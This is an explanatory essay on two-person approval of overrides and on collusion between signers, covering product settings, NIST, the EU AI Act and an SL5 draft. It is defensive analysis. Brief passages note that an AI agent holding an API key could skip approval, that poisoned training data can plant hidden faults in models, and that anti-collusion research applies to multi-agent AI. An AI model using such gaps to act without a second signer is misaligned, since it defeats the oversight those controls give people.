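# Two-person override of automated decisions, and collusion between the signers

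## How a two-person override works

Organisations let software decide whether a payment goes through, an employee may open a record, or a new version of a program may reach customers. The software makes mistakes, so many organisations let people overrule it. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's, for instance by releasing a payment it blocked. The requester is the person who asks for the override, and a signer is anyone whose recorded approval counts towards the required number. A two-person override needs two signers. It is a form of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone.

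Two-person approval is older than automated decision software. In banks, where it is called maker-checker, one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it before it takes effect. The US Air Force applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers each compare the launch order with a sealed code and then turn separate keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Under Air Force policy, each person must also know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step by the other.

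Suppose a company runs an automated risk check on every software release, and the check blocks one. The company allows 60 employees, in five teams of 12, to sign overrides. The requester is one of them and counts as the first signer, so the release needs only one more signature. Any of the other 59 can provide it, 11 from the requester's own team and 48 from the other four. Under the company's distinct-signer rule, the system checks only that the two approvals come from different people.

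### From the block to the review

The check may block a safe release, which is the usual argument for having overrides. It may also pass a dangerous one, in which case nobody requests an override and the second signer is never involved. A request doesn't prove that the block was a mistake. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on limiting what each user can do, that a system may correctly refuse someone and still offer a legitimate way to get temporary access with a second person's approval.

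The requester then files a request and gives a reason. A sentence of free text would be enough, but Barrett and colleagues prefer a reference to a bug, an incident or a customer case, because software can check it against other records. When support staff open a customer's payment details, for example, a program can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. For the blocked release, a program could confirm that the ticket exists, is still open and concerns the right product. It could not confirm that the ticket is genuine, because the requester could have opened it as a pretext.

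Before counting a signature, the system has to verify who is signing. An ordinary login may not be enough, because the people who administer logins can reset them. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, closed a gap in its approval service that could have let an identity administrator reset an approver's credentials and vote in that approver's name. The service now emails the approver a six-digit code, which the approver must enter within ten minutes and three attempts. The code does little good if the impostor can also read the approver's email, or if the approver passes the code on. Even a perfect identity check can confirm that two people signed but not how they know each other.

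The second signer then decides whether to approve the request. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers see who made the request, when, from which account, for which operation and with what comments. Google Workspace's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists similar details, plus an expiry date. These details identify the request but do not establish whether the release is safe. To judge that, the signer has to read the code change and the findings of the risk check, and no software can ensure that they do. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, lists human approval without reading among the problems the protocol does not defend against.

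The order of the two judgements also matters. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) distinguishes sequential review, in which a second person confirms or challenges a decision already made, from parallel review, in which two people assess the case without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. The company's override has to be sequential because the requester counts as a signer and has already given a verdict before anyone else reviews the case.

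The colleague must also be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who does not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over the desk. They suggest letting signers refer an approval to a security team afterwards, or having independent auditors examine a share of all approvals. They hold that a system in which nobody can say no has little value. AWS counts silence as a rejection, so a reluctant approver can let the request expire, although one person's silence has little effect in a pool of 59.

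Once the second signature arrives, the system must carry out the approved action and nothing else. If the request refers only to "the current build", the requester can change the build after the colleague has signed. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, prevents this because the colleague approves a particular fingerprint and the release system rejects any file with a different one. Narrow requests are safer for the same reason. A signer who approves one specific command knows what will follow, as Barrett and colleagues note, but approving someone's entry to a group with wide access means approving whatever that person does there. The AWS service executes the requested operation automatically when enough approvers have agreed, but only if the requester still holds the required permissions. These measures ensure that the company ships what the signer approved,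 including any defect the signer overlooked.

The system then writes a log entry. In the protocol of Shahid and colleagues, an override record contains a hash of the original output, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's identity, the reason, the policies concerned and the time. Participants can add entries to the log but not edit them, and each entry can carry the hash of the one before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain. The change of state and the log entry must happen together or not at all; otherwise a release could go out with no trace. Barrett and colleagues warn that if the override opens an interactive session on a powerful machine, the log may contain little more than a record that the session took place, and that a knowledgeable insider can evade many of the tools that record what people type.

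Even a complete log begins only when a request enters the system. If two colleagues agreed over lunch to approve an override before it was requested, the log can contain exactly the same entries as if they had reviewed the request carefully.

If the signers collude, later review is the remaining chance to catch it. The reviewer needs to understand the work but also needs some distance from the people who did it, and these requirements conflict. Barrett and colleagues report that Google has the team concerned review emergency access, because teammates can spot a well-disguised action that an outsider would miss. A central group that sees all teams at once searches for outside intruders. If the company had teams review their own overrides, two signers from the same team of 12 would make up a sixth of the people best placed to question them. Many organisations will review only a sample of overrides.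 The European Union paper on oversight warns that such reviews happen after the decision has taken effect, and that errors in the cases left out may never surface.

### Counting the signatures

"Two-person" can describe two different rules. Under the company's rule, the requester is one of the two people. Google Workspace's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which one administrator starts a sensitive action and another approves it. Under the alternative rule, the requester does not count and two other people must approve. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* distinguishes requesting from approving, and AWS recommends at least two approvers in a post on its storage blog. A request then involves at least three people, unless the requester is also on the approval team.

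The difference is easy to miss in a policy document, but a dishonest requester needs one accomplice under the company's rule and two under the stricter one. The drawback of the stricter rule is that an honest requester has to find two colleagues with time to read the request.

Both rules are cases of "k of n" approval, in which any k people out of an eligible n can authorise an action. The company's rule is 2 of 60, and the requester counts as one of the two. Cryptography has a well-known mathematical form of the idea. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret, such as the key with which a company signs its cheques, into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

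For k = 2, the construction uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point is compatible with every possible height. For larger k, a polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line, and Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number so that all candidate secrets remain equally likely. If a company protected its release key this way, no single administrator could sign a release by tampering with the approval software. Most of what follows also applies to a program that only counts approvals.

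In Shamir's cheque example, any three executives can sign, so a dishonest one needs two accomplices. If k signatures are required, a dishonest signer needs k − 1 accomplices. Raising k makes collusion harder but slows honest work, because the action fails as soon as n − k + 1 of the n approvers refuse or cannot respond. In AWS's example of five approvers and a threshold of three, three refusals stop a request. Approvers also change jobs and stop reading their email, so a nominal 3 of 5 can become 3 of 3 without anyone noticing. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test request every 90 days to find inactive approvers.

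The company is at the other extreme, since all 59 colleagues would have to refuse before a requester ran out of people to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that each colleague independently has a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad release. A requester who may ask ten of them in turn then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A large pool of signers keeps work moving, but it also lets a requester shop for a signature unless a refusal closes the request or is at least visible to the next person asked.

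### Loosening, stopping and emergencies

The company does better to let any one signer stop a release and to require two to start it again. Releasing blocked software weakens a safeguard, and if the check was right, the harm may be hard to undo. Holding back a release, or withdrawing one that is malfunctioning, usually causes delay. If stopping a release also took two people, an absent or hesitant colleague could prolong a dangerous situation.

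Both halves of this asymmetry appear in practice. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to require multi-party approval for removing a lien, which blocks the deletion of a project. By contrast, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization, its term for two-person approval, where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* has a firmer version of the same control, under which organisations do not require two people in such cases.

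The asymmetry has limits, because stopping a payment network or a hospital's record system can do serious damage, and a lone saboteur could exploit an unguarded stop button. Where a stop could do that much harm, requiring a second person's approval may be worth the delay, or the organisation can limit access to the button.

Changes to the approval system count as loosening too. An administrator who can reduce the required signatures from two to one without anyone else's approval doesn't need a second signer. To prevent this, Snowflake, a data-storage company, requires every approval policy to include a rule that protects the policy itself, according to its documentation, *Multi-party Approval*. The rule also covers the login settings that determine who can pose as an approver.

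Sometimes the loosening is urgent, as when the blocked release repairs an outage at three in the morning and no second signer is awake. An emergency override, also called break-glass access, is a faster path with fewer prior checks, which the organisation normally logs and reviews afterwards. NIST envisages one for threats to human life or to an organisation's critical functions, with conditions fixed in advance and an audit record. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use and test it regularly. They worry that without a culture of careful auditing, break-glass use can become routine and the audits a formality. Anyone with access who was willing to call a request urgent could then act without a second signer.

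### Four threats

The second signature is meant to guard against three threats, and the second signer has to do something different for each. The most ordinary is honest error, such as when the requester misreads the risk report or attaches the wrong file. The second signer may notice the mistake if they know the system and take the time to check.

The second signer's attention is only part of the defence against one dishonest insider. The signer must also be ready to refuse a person they may like or report to. Barrett and colleagues also count deterrence, since an employee who has to show a harmful change to somebody else risks disciplinary action. The insider can still try to disguise the change well enough to pass review, which is harder than simply making it, but possible.

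An attacker who steals one account can file a request in its owner's name but still needs another person's approval. The colleague may approve because they trust the name on the request, and phoning the supposed requester would expose the fraud faster than reviewing the code. This protection also depends on the attacker having only one account. Barrett and colleagues observe that the people involved in an approval often use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can perhaps break into many. They propose that the requester confirm risky operations on a separately secured phone, in addition to the colleague's approval. Phone confirmation alone does not stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request.

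The fourth threat is collusion, in which the signers agree to approve something that the rule was meant to stop. Unlike with the other three threats, every step can work as designed. The reason refers to a real ticket, both identities are genuine, the system ships exactly the file that both people approved, and the log is complete. Shamir recommended his scheme for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but colleagues who share a manager and a deadline may not fit that description. The distinct-signer rule does not test whether they do, so a dishonest requester at the company needs to win over only one of 59 people and can choose which one.

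## What laws, standards and products require of the second signer

Written rules on two-person approval differ in how independent the second signer must be from the first. The loosest require only a second account. Stricter ones require a second person, someone in another role or unit, or someone who reports to another manager. The company's distinct-signer rule requires only a second person. NIST's control on dual authorization, the two-person clause in the European Union's AI Act, and several commercial products require about the same. Small differences in their wording change how many accomplices a dishonest requester needs.

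### Actions that need no second signer

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the NIST catalogue, reproduces NIST's control on dual authorization, AC-3(2). The control requires organisations to enforce dual authorization for whichever privileged commands or other actions they specify, so a company could leave out overrides of automated decisions and still comply.

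Barrett and colleagues suggest filling such blanks by grading access by how much damage it could do. In their example, the power to change infrastructure is high-risk even when everyone in the company can see the data it handles. By the same reasoning, the company could let one person override a block on an internal test tool but require two people to override a block on a release that reaches customers.

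Vendors make some of these choices for their customers. In Google Workspace, multi-party approval is off by default, and administrators turn it on for the actions they select. Snowflake lets customers protect a fixed list of operations, including disabling a user's multi-factor authentication and changing the guardrails on Cortex, Snowflake's AI service. Loosening the guardrails is close to an override because it may let through something the software would have blocked.

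A product's default settings may let one person avoid the second signer. North Pole Security makes a management console for Santa, a tool that controls which programs may run on an organisation's Macs. According to its documentation, *Multi-Party Approval* (2026), a new rule needs approval by default only if it applies to the machines tagged "global". One administrator could presumably create the same rule for each smaller group of machines and never need a second signer. An organisation can prevent this by widening the condition, and removing protection from an action always requires approval while the feature is on.

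### A second account or a second person

Approval software compares accounts, but different accounts don't always belong to different people. An administrator may have two, and many accounts belong to programs. Snowflake does not let service users, its accounts for software, act as approvers. It also requires multi-party approval before an administrator can reset an approver's password or change the approver's email address. This guards against the same account takeover as AWS's emailed code.

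North Pole Security likewise bars API keys, which programs use to log in, from approving or rejecting anything. However, its documentation describes an optional exemption that lets requests made with an API key skip approval, intended for automation that should not wait for a human. With this exemption on, an administrator who already holds a suitable key can act alone, as can an AI agent using one. The company closes part of this gap by always requiring approval to create a new key.

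These precautions keep programs from signing, but they do not establish that two ordinary accounts belong to two different employees. That depends on how carefully the organisation issues accounts.

Products also differ on whether requesters may approve their own requests. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, forbids it in every workflow, and its *Policies, approvals, and governance* states that no permission or policy can lift the ban. But the ban does not affect requests that skip the approval queue. A member with both the "Execute" permission and permission to initiate an action can complete the action alone, unless the organisation has set that workflow to always require approval.

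Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, prevents self-approval in some configurations and allows it in others. According to Okta's *Access Request Expected Reviewer Self-Attestation Behavior*, if a customer assigns approvals to a group, the group's owners or the requester's manager, Okta does not assign the task to the requester. If nobody else is eligible, it leaves the task unassigned. But if the customer names one specific user as the approver, that user can approve their own request. For example, if a small firm names its only database administrator as the approver for database access, the administrator can grant themselves that access.

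In Snowflake, two settings determine whether a second person must approve a request. The first is the number of approvals a rule requires, which can be from 1 to 20 and is two by default. The second is whether a requester who is a listed approver can give one of those approvals, which is allowed by default. If a customer lowers the number to one and keeps the second default, a listed approver can apparently authorise their own request. Snowflake promotes the feature as a way to ensure that no administrator acts alone, so it recommends requiring at least two approvals for every rule.

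Products also differ on whether the requester counts towards the total. With Snowflake's defaults, a request that needs two approvals involves two people if the requester is a listed approver and three if not. North Pole Security automatically counts the requester as the first approver but gives them no vote, so a setting of two always means the requester and one other administrator. For protecting backups, AWS calls for a team of three to 20 approvers and at least two approvals in its instructions.

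A requester who needs two accomplices in the AWS team is more likely to find them if the team is large. Suppose each approver independently has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to collude. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.7 per cent in a team of three and about 26 per cent in a team of 20.

A refusal can help if it is entered before the request is approved. At both Snowflake and Kraken, a single rejection ends a request, which makes it harder for a requester to keep asking until someone agrees. But Snowflake approves a request as soon as enough people have voted for it. In a pre-arranged override, the accomplice knows the request is coming and can sign it before an honest approver has opened the notification, so a large pool of approvers adds little protection if two votes are enough.

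### Two authorised individuals, in rotation

NIST's explanatory text describes dual authorization as requiring the approval of "two authorized individuals". This description excludes anyone without the necessary rights, but it does not exclude two authorized people who share a desk.

To reduce the risk of collusion, NIST suggests in the same text that "organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties" (quoted by Thiergart and colleagues). The suggestion appears in the discussion that accompanies the control, not in the sentence that organisations must implement, so it is not a requirement. An organisation that considers rotation and decides against it has still followed the advice. NIST also does not specify how often the duties should rotate or who should draw up the rota.

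How much rotation achieves depends on those details. Suppose the company put one colleague on signing duty each week and published the rota. A dishonest requester with an accomplice among the 59 could wait for the accomplice's week or have the accomplice swap shifts. This rotation would delay the override and might break up a pair who had grown used to signing for each other, but it would do little to stop a dishonest request that could wait.

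Collusion would be harder to arrange if the system picked the second signer at random for each request. A requester with one accomplice would have a 1 in 59 chance of getting that person, or about 1.7 per cent. The requester might then withdraw the request and file it again. Over 20 attempts, the chance of getting the accomplice at least once would be 1 − (58/59)²⁰, or about 29 per cent. To prevent this, the company could keep the same signer for every request about the same release, or treat repeated withdrawals as a reason to investigate.

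Some commercial software can rotate approvers. One of Okta's assignment options passes approvals around all the members of a team and skips the requester. If the requester is the team's only member, the task stays unassigned. The rotation changes which team member signs but doesn't bring in anyone from outside the team.

Both methods make it more likely that the second signer lacks the knowledge to judge the request. A requester who chooses freely will often, with good reason, choose the colleague who knows the code. A signer drawn at random from five teams may never have worked on the product, and may approve the release because they cannot tell what is wrong with it. Rotation works best where everyone eligible can judge the request, but those people are likely to be close colleagues.

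### Two verifiers under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means using software to recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. The rule covers acting on the system's result, not overriding it. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's provision on human oversight, an organisation may not act on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

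Suppose a camera at a stadium matches a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. Under the Act, two people must each check the match before staff turn the visitor away because of it. If either person thinks the faces differ, staff cannot act on the match, so one person is enough to override the machine.

A separate paragraph of Article 14 covers overruling a system and applies to high-risk AI systems in general. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The paragraph does not require a second person, so an organisation that requires two signatures for an override goes further than this part of the Act.

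Because of this difference, a dishonest stadium employee could let a banned friend through the gate by declining to confirm a correct match, without an accomplice. But to exclude an innocent visitor, the employee would need a false match from the machine and a second verifier willing to confirm it. The rule serves its purpose of protecting people from wrong identifications, but gives little protection against someone who suppresses a correct one.

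The verifiers can be close colleagues, such as the system's operator and someone at the next desk. Recital 73 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law, states that they "could be from one or more entities" and may include the person operating the system. It also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs.

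"Separately" suggests that each person should check the match themselves, as in a parallel review. But neither the article nor the recital requires the verifiers to work out of each other's sight or to keep their answers secret until both have decided.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where European or national law considers verification by two people disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

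None of this is in force yet for biometric systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the duty to them from 2 December 2027. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. A system on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

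### Another role

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a second person and also specifies who one of the two must be. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state-backed attackers. A non-profit task force published the draft in March 2026 as a set of additions to the NIST catalogue. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic are named among the contributors, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing does not imply endorsing everything in the document. The draft therefore does not show what either laboratory requires of its own staff.

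The draft adds a provision on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to the dual authorization control. Copying the weights in effect copies the model. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and calls for at least one custodian, a person cleared to the highest level, to take part in dual authorization for weight operations. Vetting for the upper levels includes interviews with the person and with referees, and custodians also accept close monitoring and restrictions after they leave the job.

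The company's 60 employees form 1,770 possible pairs. If six employees were custodians, only 339 of those pairs, or about 19 per cent, would include at least one custodian. An ordinary employee who wanted to collude would have to persuade one of those six, rather than any of the other 59 employees.

The rule would change nothing for a dishonest custodian, who already satisfies its requirement for at least one custodian and could still get the other signature from any of the 59 colleagues. The protection therefore depends on the vetting of the six custodians. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can vet people less thoroughly than a sophisticated adversary would warrant. They value dual authorization partly because it limits what one compromised person can do, but that argument doesn't cover two people who collude.

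The draft also applies the rule to physical access. Only custodians may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This makes it harder for one person to tamper with a machine unobserved. But if few people hold the clearance, the same ones will often be on duty together and develop the familiarity that the advice on rotation is meant to limit.

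One part of the draft deals directly with an override, the release of data that software has quarantined. All data from outside must first go into an isolated staging area, where software screens it for hostile content, such as training examples designed to plant a hidden fault in a model, and quarantines whatever it flags. A person must review quarantined data before the organisation clears or rejects it, although the organisation may limit the review to a sample if its workload demands. The control on human review does not set a number of reviewers, so one person could clear data that the software had blocked unless the organisation adds such releases to its own list of actions that need dual authorization.

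The contrast with model weights is hard to justify on grounds of harm alone, since Thiergart and colleagues warn that hostile data could lead to sabotaged research or stolen models. The reason is probably practical. Screening may flag far more items than there are operations on the weights, and having two reviewers for each item would double the work. An organisation could compromise by letting one person reject quarantined data but requiring two to release it, at least for training data.

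By contrast, Google Workspace has required since June 2025 that an administrator who reviews a sensitive action hold the privilege to request that action as well as the privilege to review it. Google's reason is that people without the authority to do something themselves should not be able to authorise it for others. The requirement makes reviewers more likely to understand what they are approving.

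It also draws both signers from the same group. An administrator who reviews a request one week can make one the next, so two administrators can agree to approve each other's requests. The same is true of North Pole Security's product, whose approvers all hold the same administrator role. A signer whose job never involves making such requests has less to gain from trading approvals, but may also know less about the work.

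GitLab, a company that makes software for developers, has a *Teleport Approver Workflow* for temporary access to its internal systems. Someone who wants to change data in the live systems generally needs approval from a site reliability or database reliability engineer, specialists who keep those systems running. The workflow specifies the approver's role but doesn't compare it with the requester's. A product developer's request therefore goes to someone with a different job and probably different priorities, while a reliability engineer's request may go to a teammate.

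### Another unit or another manager

At GitLab, requests only to read data in the live systems generally go to the requester's direct manager, which puts the two signers closer together in the reporting line. If the manager is unavailable, any available engineering manager can review the request. The approver checks that it links to a permanent record, usually an issue in GitLab's own tracker, that explains why the person needs access now and what they intend to do with it. Access expires after 12 hours, and renewing it requires the same process.

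The direct manager is a reasonable choice for second signer because a manager usually knows what the requester is working on and can tell whether the explanation makes sense. A manager also outranks the requester, which makes it easier to refuse.

A manager who wants access for an improper purpose can also use this authority to tell a subordinate to request it, and then approve the request. The log will contain two names, although one person made the decision and the other may have felt unable to refuse. This is easier for a manager and a direct report than for any other pair of signers in a company.

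GitLab's fallback reduces that risk somewhat, because an engineering manager from elsewhere has less reason to go along with the requester. However, requesters may also ask an approver directly, and any people manager in the engineering and security departments can approve read-only access to the live systems. Requesters customarily go to their own manager but can go to another, so they have some choice of signer.

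Okta builds the same custom into its software, with an option that automatically routes a request to the requester's manager. The only check Okta describes for this option is whether the manager and the requester are the same person. Since Okta can already look up who reports to whom, a different-team rule could use that information to reject signers who are too close to the requester.

Barrett and colleagues accurately describe Google's multi-party authorization as protection against "unilateral insider risk", since it addresses an insider acting alone rather than signers who collude. For pressure on signers, they propose referral to a security team and independent audits, both of which come after the approval. They don't propose that the second signer come from another team.

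They also note that a reviewer inside the organisation may be a close friend of the person under review or may want the organisation to succeed, while an outside auditor is free of those ties but may want to be hired again. Moving the second signature to another unit can therefore replace one kind of dependence with another. If the company's risk department signed overrides and the head of product development set its budget, the signers would be in different teams but both would still answer to product development.

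If every approver is unavailable, or a faulty policy has locked out the legitimate administrators, a Snowflake customer can open a formal ticket with Snowflake Support, whose staff can intervene. They share no manager or budget with the customer's employees, so informal collusion is unlikely, but they are also poorly placed to know whether the customer's business needs the change. The strength of this safeguard depends largely on how Support verifies the emergency and who at the customer may declare one.

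For everyday approvals, a Snowflake customer could separate requesters from approvers manually by listing only members of the risk department as approvers and no longer counting requesters' own approvals. Any request from product development would then need signatures from another unit. But a Snowflake rule lists named users and has no field for their teams or managers. If a listed approver moved from the risk department to product development, the rule would keep accepting their signature until someone edited the list. Snowflake recommends reviewing the list every quarter, so the approver could sign requests from their new teammates for up to three months.

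North Pole Security's product offers more flexible conditions, but they determine when a request needs approval. Its expressions can refer to the request and the item it would change, neither of which provides a way to compare the two signers. An organisation that wanted to compare them would need a framework that uses facts about people. Barrett and colleagues describe access decisions based on a user's role and group memberships. They add that poor data leads to wrong decisions, so a rule comparing signers would depend on the accuracy of the company's record of who works where.

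## Why two different signers may not be two independent judgements

The theory behind two-person approval requires less than the strictest of these rules. Computer scientists in the 1970s argued that when different people hold the two keys to a lock, a single accident, trick or betrayal is no longer enough to open it. That argument does not cover two keyholders who agree to open the lock together, and neither does later work.

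Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed that organisations grant access according to a person's role, such as bank teller or accounting supervisor. Their rule for separating duties only prevents one person from both initiating and authorising a payment. They value it as a deterrent to fraud, but they do not discuss cooperation between the initiator and the authoriser.

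Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe two ways to enforce the requirement. Under static separation, nobody who can initiate payments can ever authorise them, so the system only has to check roles. Under dynamic separation, an employee may do both, but not for the same payment, so the system has to check user IDs as well. They warn that the static version can be so rigid that it costs more than the fraud it prevents. The company's distinct-signer rule is dynamic, since any of the 60 employees can request an override today and sign someone else's tomorrow. Clark and Wilson's older scheme, from 1987, also enforces separation by user ID. In all these designs the computer compares identifiers, and the organisation has to make sure that the people behind them judge independently.

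The theory accounts for how many people a fraud requires, but not for their relationships. If one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque, a fraud requires all three to collude, and they are easier to persuade if they are old friends than if they are strangers.

### Identical records

For each override, the company's software receives a record, r, of the request, the file's fingerprint, the two identities, the two signatures and the times. Any rule the software applies is a function f that turns r into "accept" or "reject".

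The same release could have two different histories. In one, the requester and the second signer each read the code and honestly conclude that the automated check was wrong. In the other, they agree beforehand to approve the file whatever it contains. If both histories produce the same r, then f(r) is also the same, so the software cannot accept the honest override and reject the pre-arranged one, however elaborate f is. It cannot rely on its own assessment of the file either, because it has already blocked the release, and the company allows overrides because people sometimes know better.

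Adding steps to the approval doesn't remove the problem if an accomplice can complete them too. Accomplices can write a paragraph of justification, wait ten minutes before signing, or answer questions about the code. They may answer better than an honest signer because they have already discussed the release at length.

This argument applies only when the two records are the same. A company can add information that colluding signers cannot choose freely, such as who reports to whom, or look for patterns that are more common among them. Such a pattern is evidence of collusion but not proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that one override in 1,000 is pre-arranged, and that the second signature arrives within a minute in 60 per cent of pre-arranged overrides and 20 per cent of honest ones. A fast signature then triples the probability of collusion, but only to about 0.3 per cent. Colluding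 signers can also delay the second signature once they learn that fast ones look suspicious.

Stronger cryptography does not prevent collusion, because it protects against forged approvals and a colluding pair's approvals are genuine. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes an unusually strict design for firms that hold digital assets for clients. The design separates who approved from whether enough people approved, which many systems establish together. Each member uses an ordinary digital signature to show who approved, and the members jointly produce a number called a seal to show that enough of them did.

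The seal builds on Shamir's method of splitting a secret. The software converts the requested operation into a number x, and the seal is k₁x + k₂, calculated modulo a large prime. No member knows k₁ or k₂, but each holds a share of both and uses them to calculate a share of the seal. Obtaining the seal takes shares from t members. Each pair of secrets works only once, so nobody can reuse an old approval.

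This design stops an attack that defeats systems that only count signatures. A thief who steals the signing keys of t members can sign in their names but cannot produce the seal without their shares. However, the guarantee only covers an adversary who controls fewer than t members. If t is two, two colluding members have both keys and both sets of shares, and they only have to follow the protocol. They will pass the final test, which checks the signatures, the shares, the seal and whether the secrets are unused.

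Porechna also outlines more elaborate policies, such as requiring more approvals for larger transactions or capping the running total. These policies could force two conspirators to find a third or reduce what they can take, but would still not reveal why the members agreed.

### When errors overlap

Two signers can also be wrong together without having agreed on anything. Let p be the probability that a signer approves a bad release, and assume that it is the same for both. Let ρ be the correlation between their decisions on bad releases, where 0 means that the decisions are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. The probability that both approve is

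p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both signers would approve a bad release if they were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two approvals occur together than they would by chance. Dividing the sum by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that the second signer approves a bad release that the first has already approved. The table's values for p (5 per cent) and ρ are invented.

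| Correlation ρ | Both approve a bad release | Second approves, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the signers err independently, the second signer stops 19 of every 20 bad releases that the first would have let through. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second signer stops fewer than half, and at a correlation of 1 stops none. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples how often both err. The last column is more relevant to the company, where the requester always signs first.

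A correlation near 0.5 can arise without collusion, even between two signers who never speak, because the same bad releases are hard for both to spot. Suppose that one bad release in ten is well disguised, that each signer independently approves such a release half the time, and that neither approves any of the other nine. Each signer's overall error rate is then 5 per cent, as before. Both approve a quarter of the disguised releases, or 2.5 per cent of all bad ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

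Colleagues on one team probably share more blind spots than two people with different training. They often learned the job from each other, and they may rely on the same monitoring screen or hold the same mistaken belief about how a component works.

Training all the signers better reduces p but may not change the correlation. If the company halved each signer's error rate to 2.5 per cent and ρ stayed at 0.5, the pair would approve about 1.3 per cent of bad releases. Two independent signers with the original 5 per cent error rate would approve 0.25 per cent, about a fifth as many. A somewhat less expert second signer who makes different mistakes can therefore be worth choosing, although someone who doesn't understand the release at all would have a much higher p.

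Collusion is more extreme than any of this, since the second approval is certain for the releases that the agreement covers. It is also selective. Two conspirators may review 99 overrides conscientiously and collude on the hundredth because it is worth something to them. The correlation between their decisions over all 100 could look ordinary.

### Choosing the signer

The formula applies to a signer whom the requester did not choose. Requesters at the company can choose their signer, so the average signer is a poor guide to the risk. If each colleague has the invented 5 per cent chance of signing a bad release, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of the requester's 11 teammates would sign is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 per cent. Among all 59 colleagues, it is about 95 per cent.

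A requester who picked a teammate at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time, while one who could tell exactly who was willing would succeed 43 per cent of the time without asking anyone else. Real requesters fall between the two. After a few years on a team, people know which colleagues read every line and which sign in a hurry, and they can learn this without proposing anything improper.

Similarity between colleagues weakens the control when both signers must approve, but it has the opposite effect when a requester needs only one willing person among many, because similar colleagues offer less choice. Suppose that one team in ten is lax and that each member of such a team would sign with a probability of one half, while nobody on the other teams would. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that a team of 11 possible signers includes a willing one is about 10 per cent, compared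 with 43 per cent if each person's willingness were independent. Requesters on a lax team are almost certain to find a signer, and a company that looked only at the average would not notice that team.

Honest requesters can weaken the rule in the same way. They go to whoever responds fastest, and that person may be the one who reads least. Over time, a few people could end up signing most of the overrides without any agreement to collude.

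### Why colleagues keep an agreement

A conspirator has to find an accomplice, and the two have to trust each other. Economists have studied this problem mostly among firms that fix prices or rig bids. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review that research before applying it to software agents. They report that collusion is easier when the group is small, its members deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others do, and all of them clearly gain. It also lasts longer when outsiders find it hard to join, members can detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring is weak.

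The comparison between firms and employees is loose, but a team of 12 meets several of these conditions. Its members see each other daily, and new people rarely join. The approval log also helps conspirators, because each can use it to check whether the other signed as promised.

A shared target can make an override benefit both signers. If every team member receives a bonus when the release ships by Friday, neither the requester nor the second signer needs to bribe the other to ignore a block that would delay it. They may not think of this as collusion. Any harm falls on customers or on the team that has to repair the damage.

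A subordinate may sign out of fear, with nothing to gain. Refusing a manager who wants a signature brings some harm F, perhaps a poor performance review. If the subordinate signs a bad override, the company discovers it with probability q and imposes a penalty L. If only these harms matter to the subordinate, signing is better when qL is less than F. With invented values of 2 per cent for q, 100 for L and 5 for F, the expected penalty for signing is 2, so the subordinate signs. The company could change that decision by raising the chance of discovery above 5 per cent, or by limiting the manager's power to punish a refusal so that F falls below 2.

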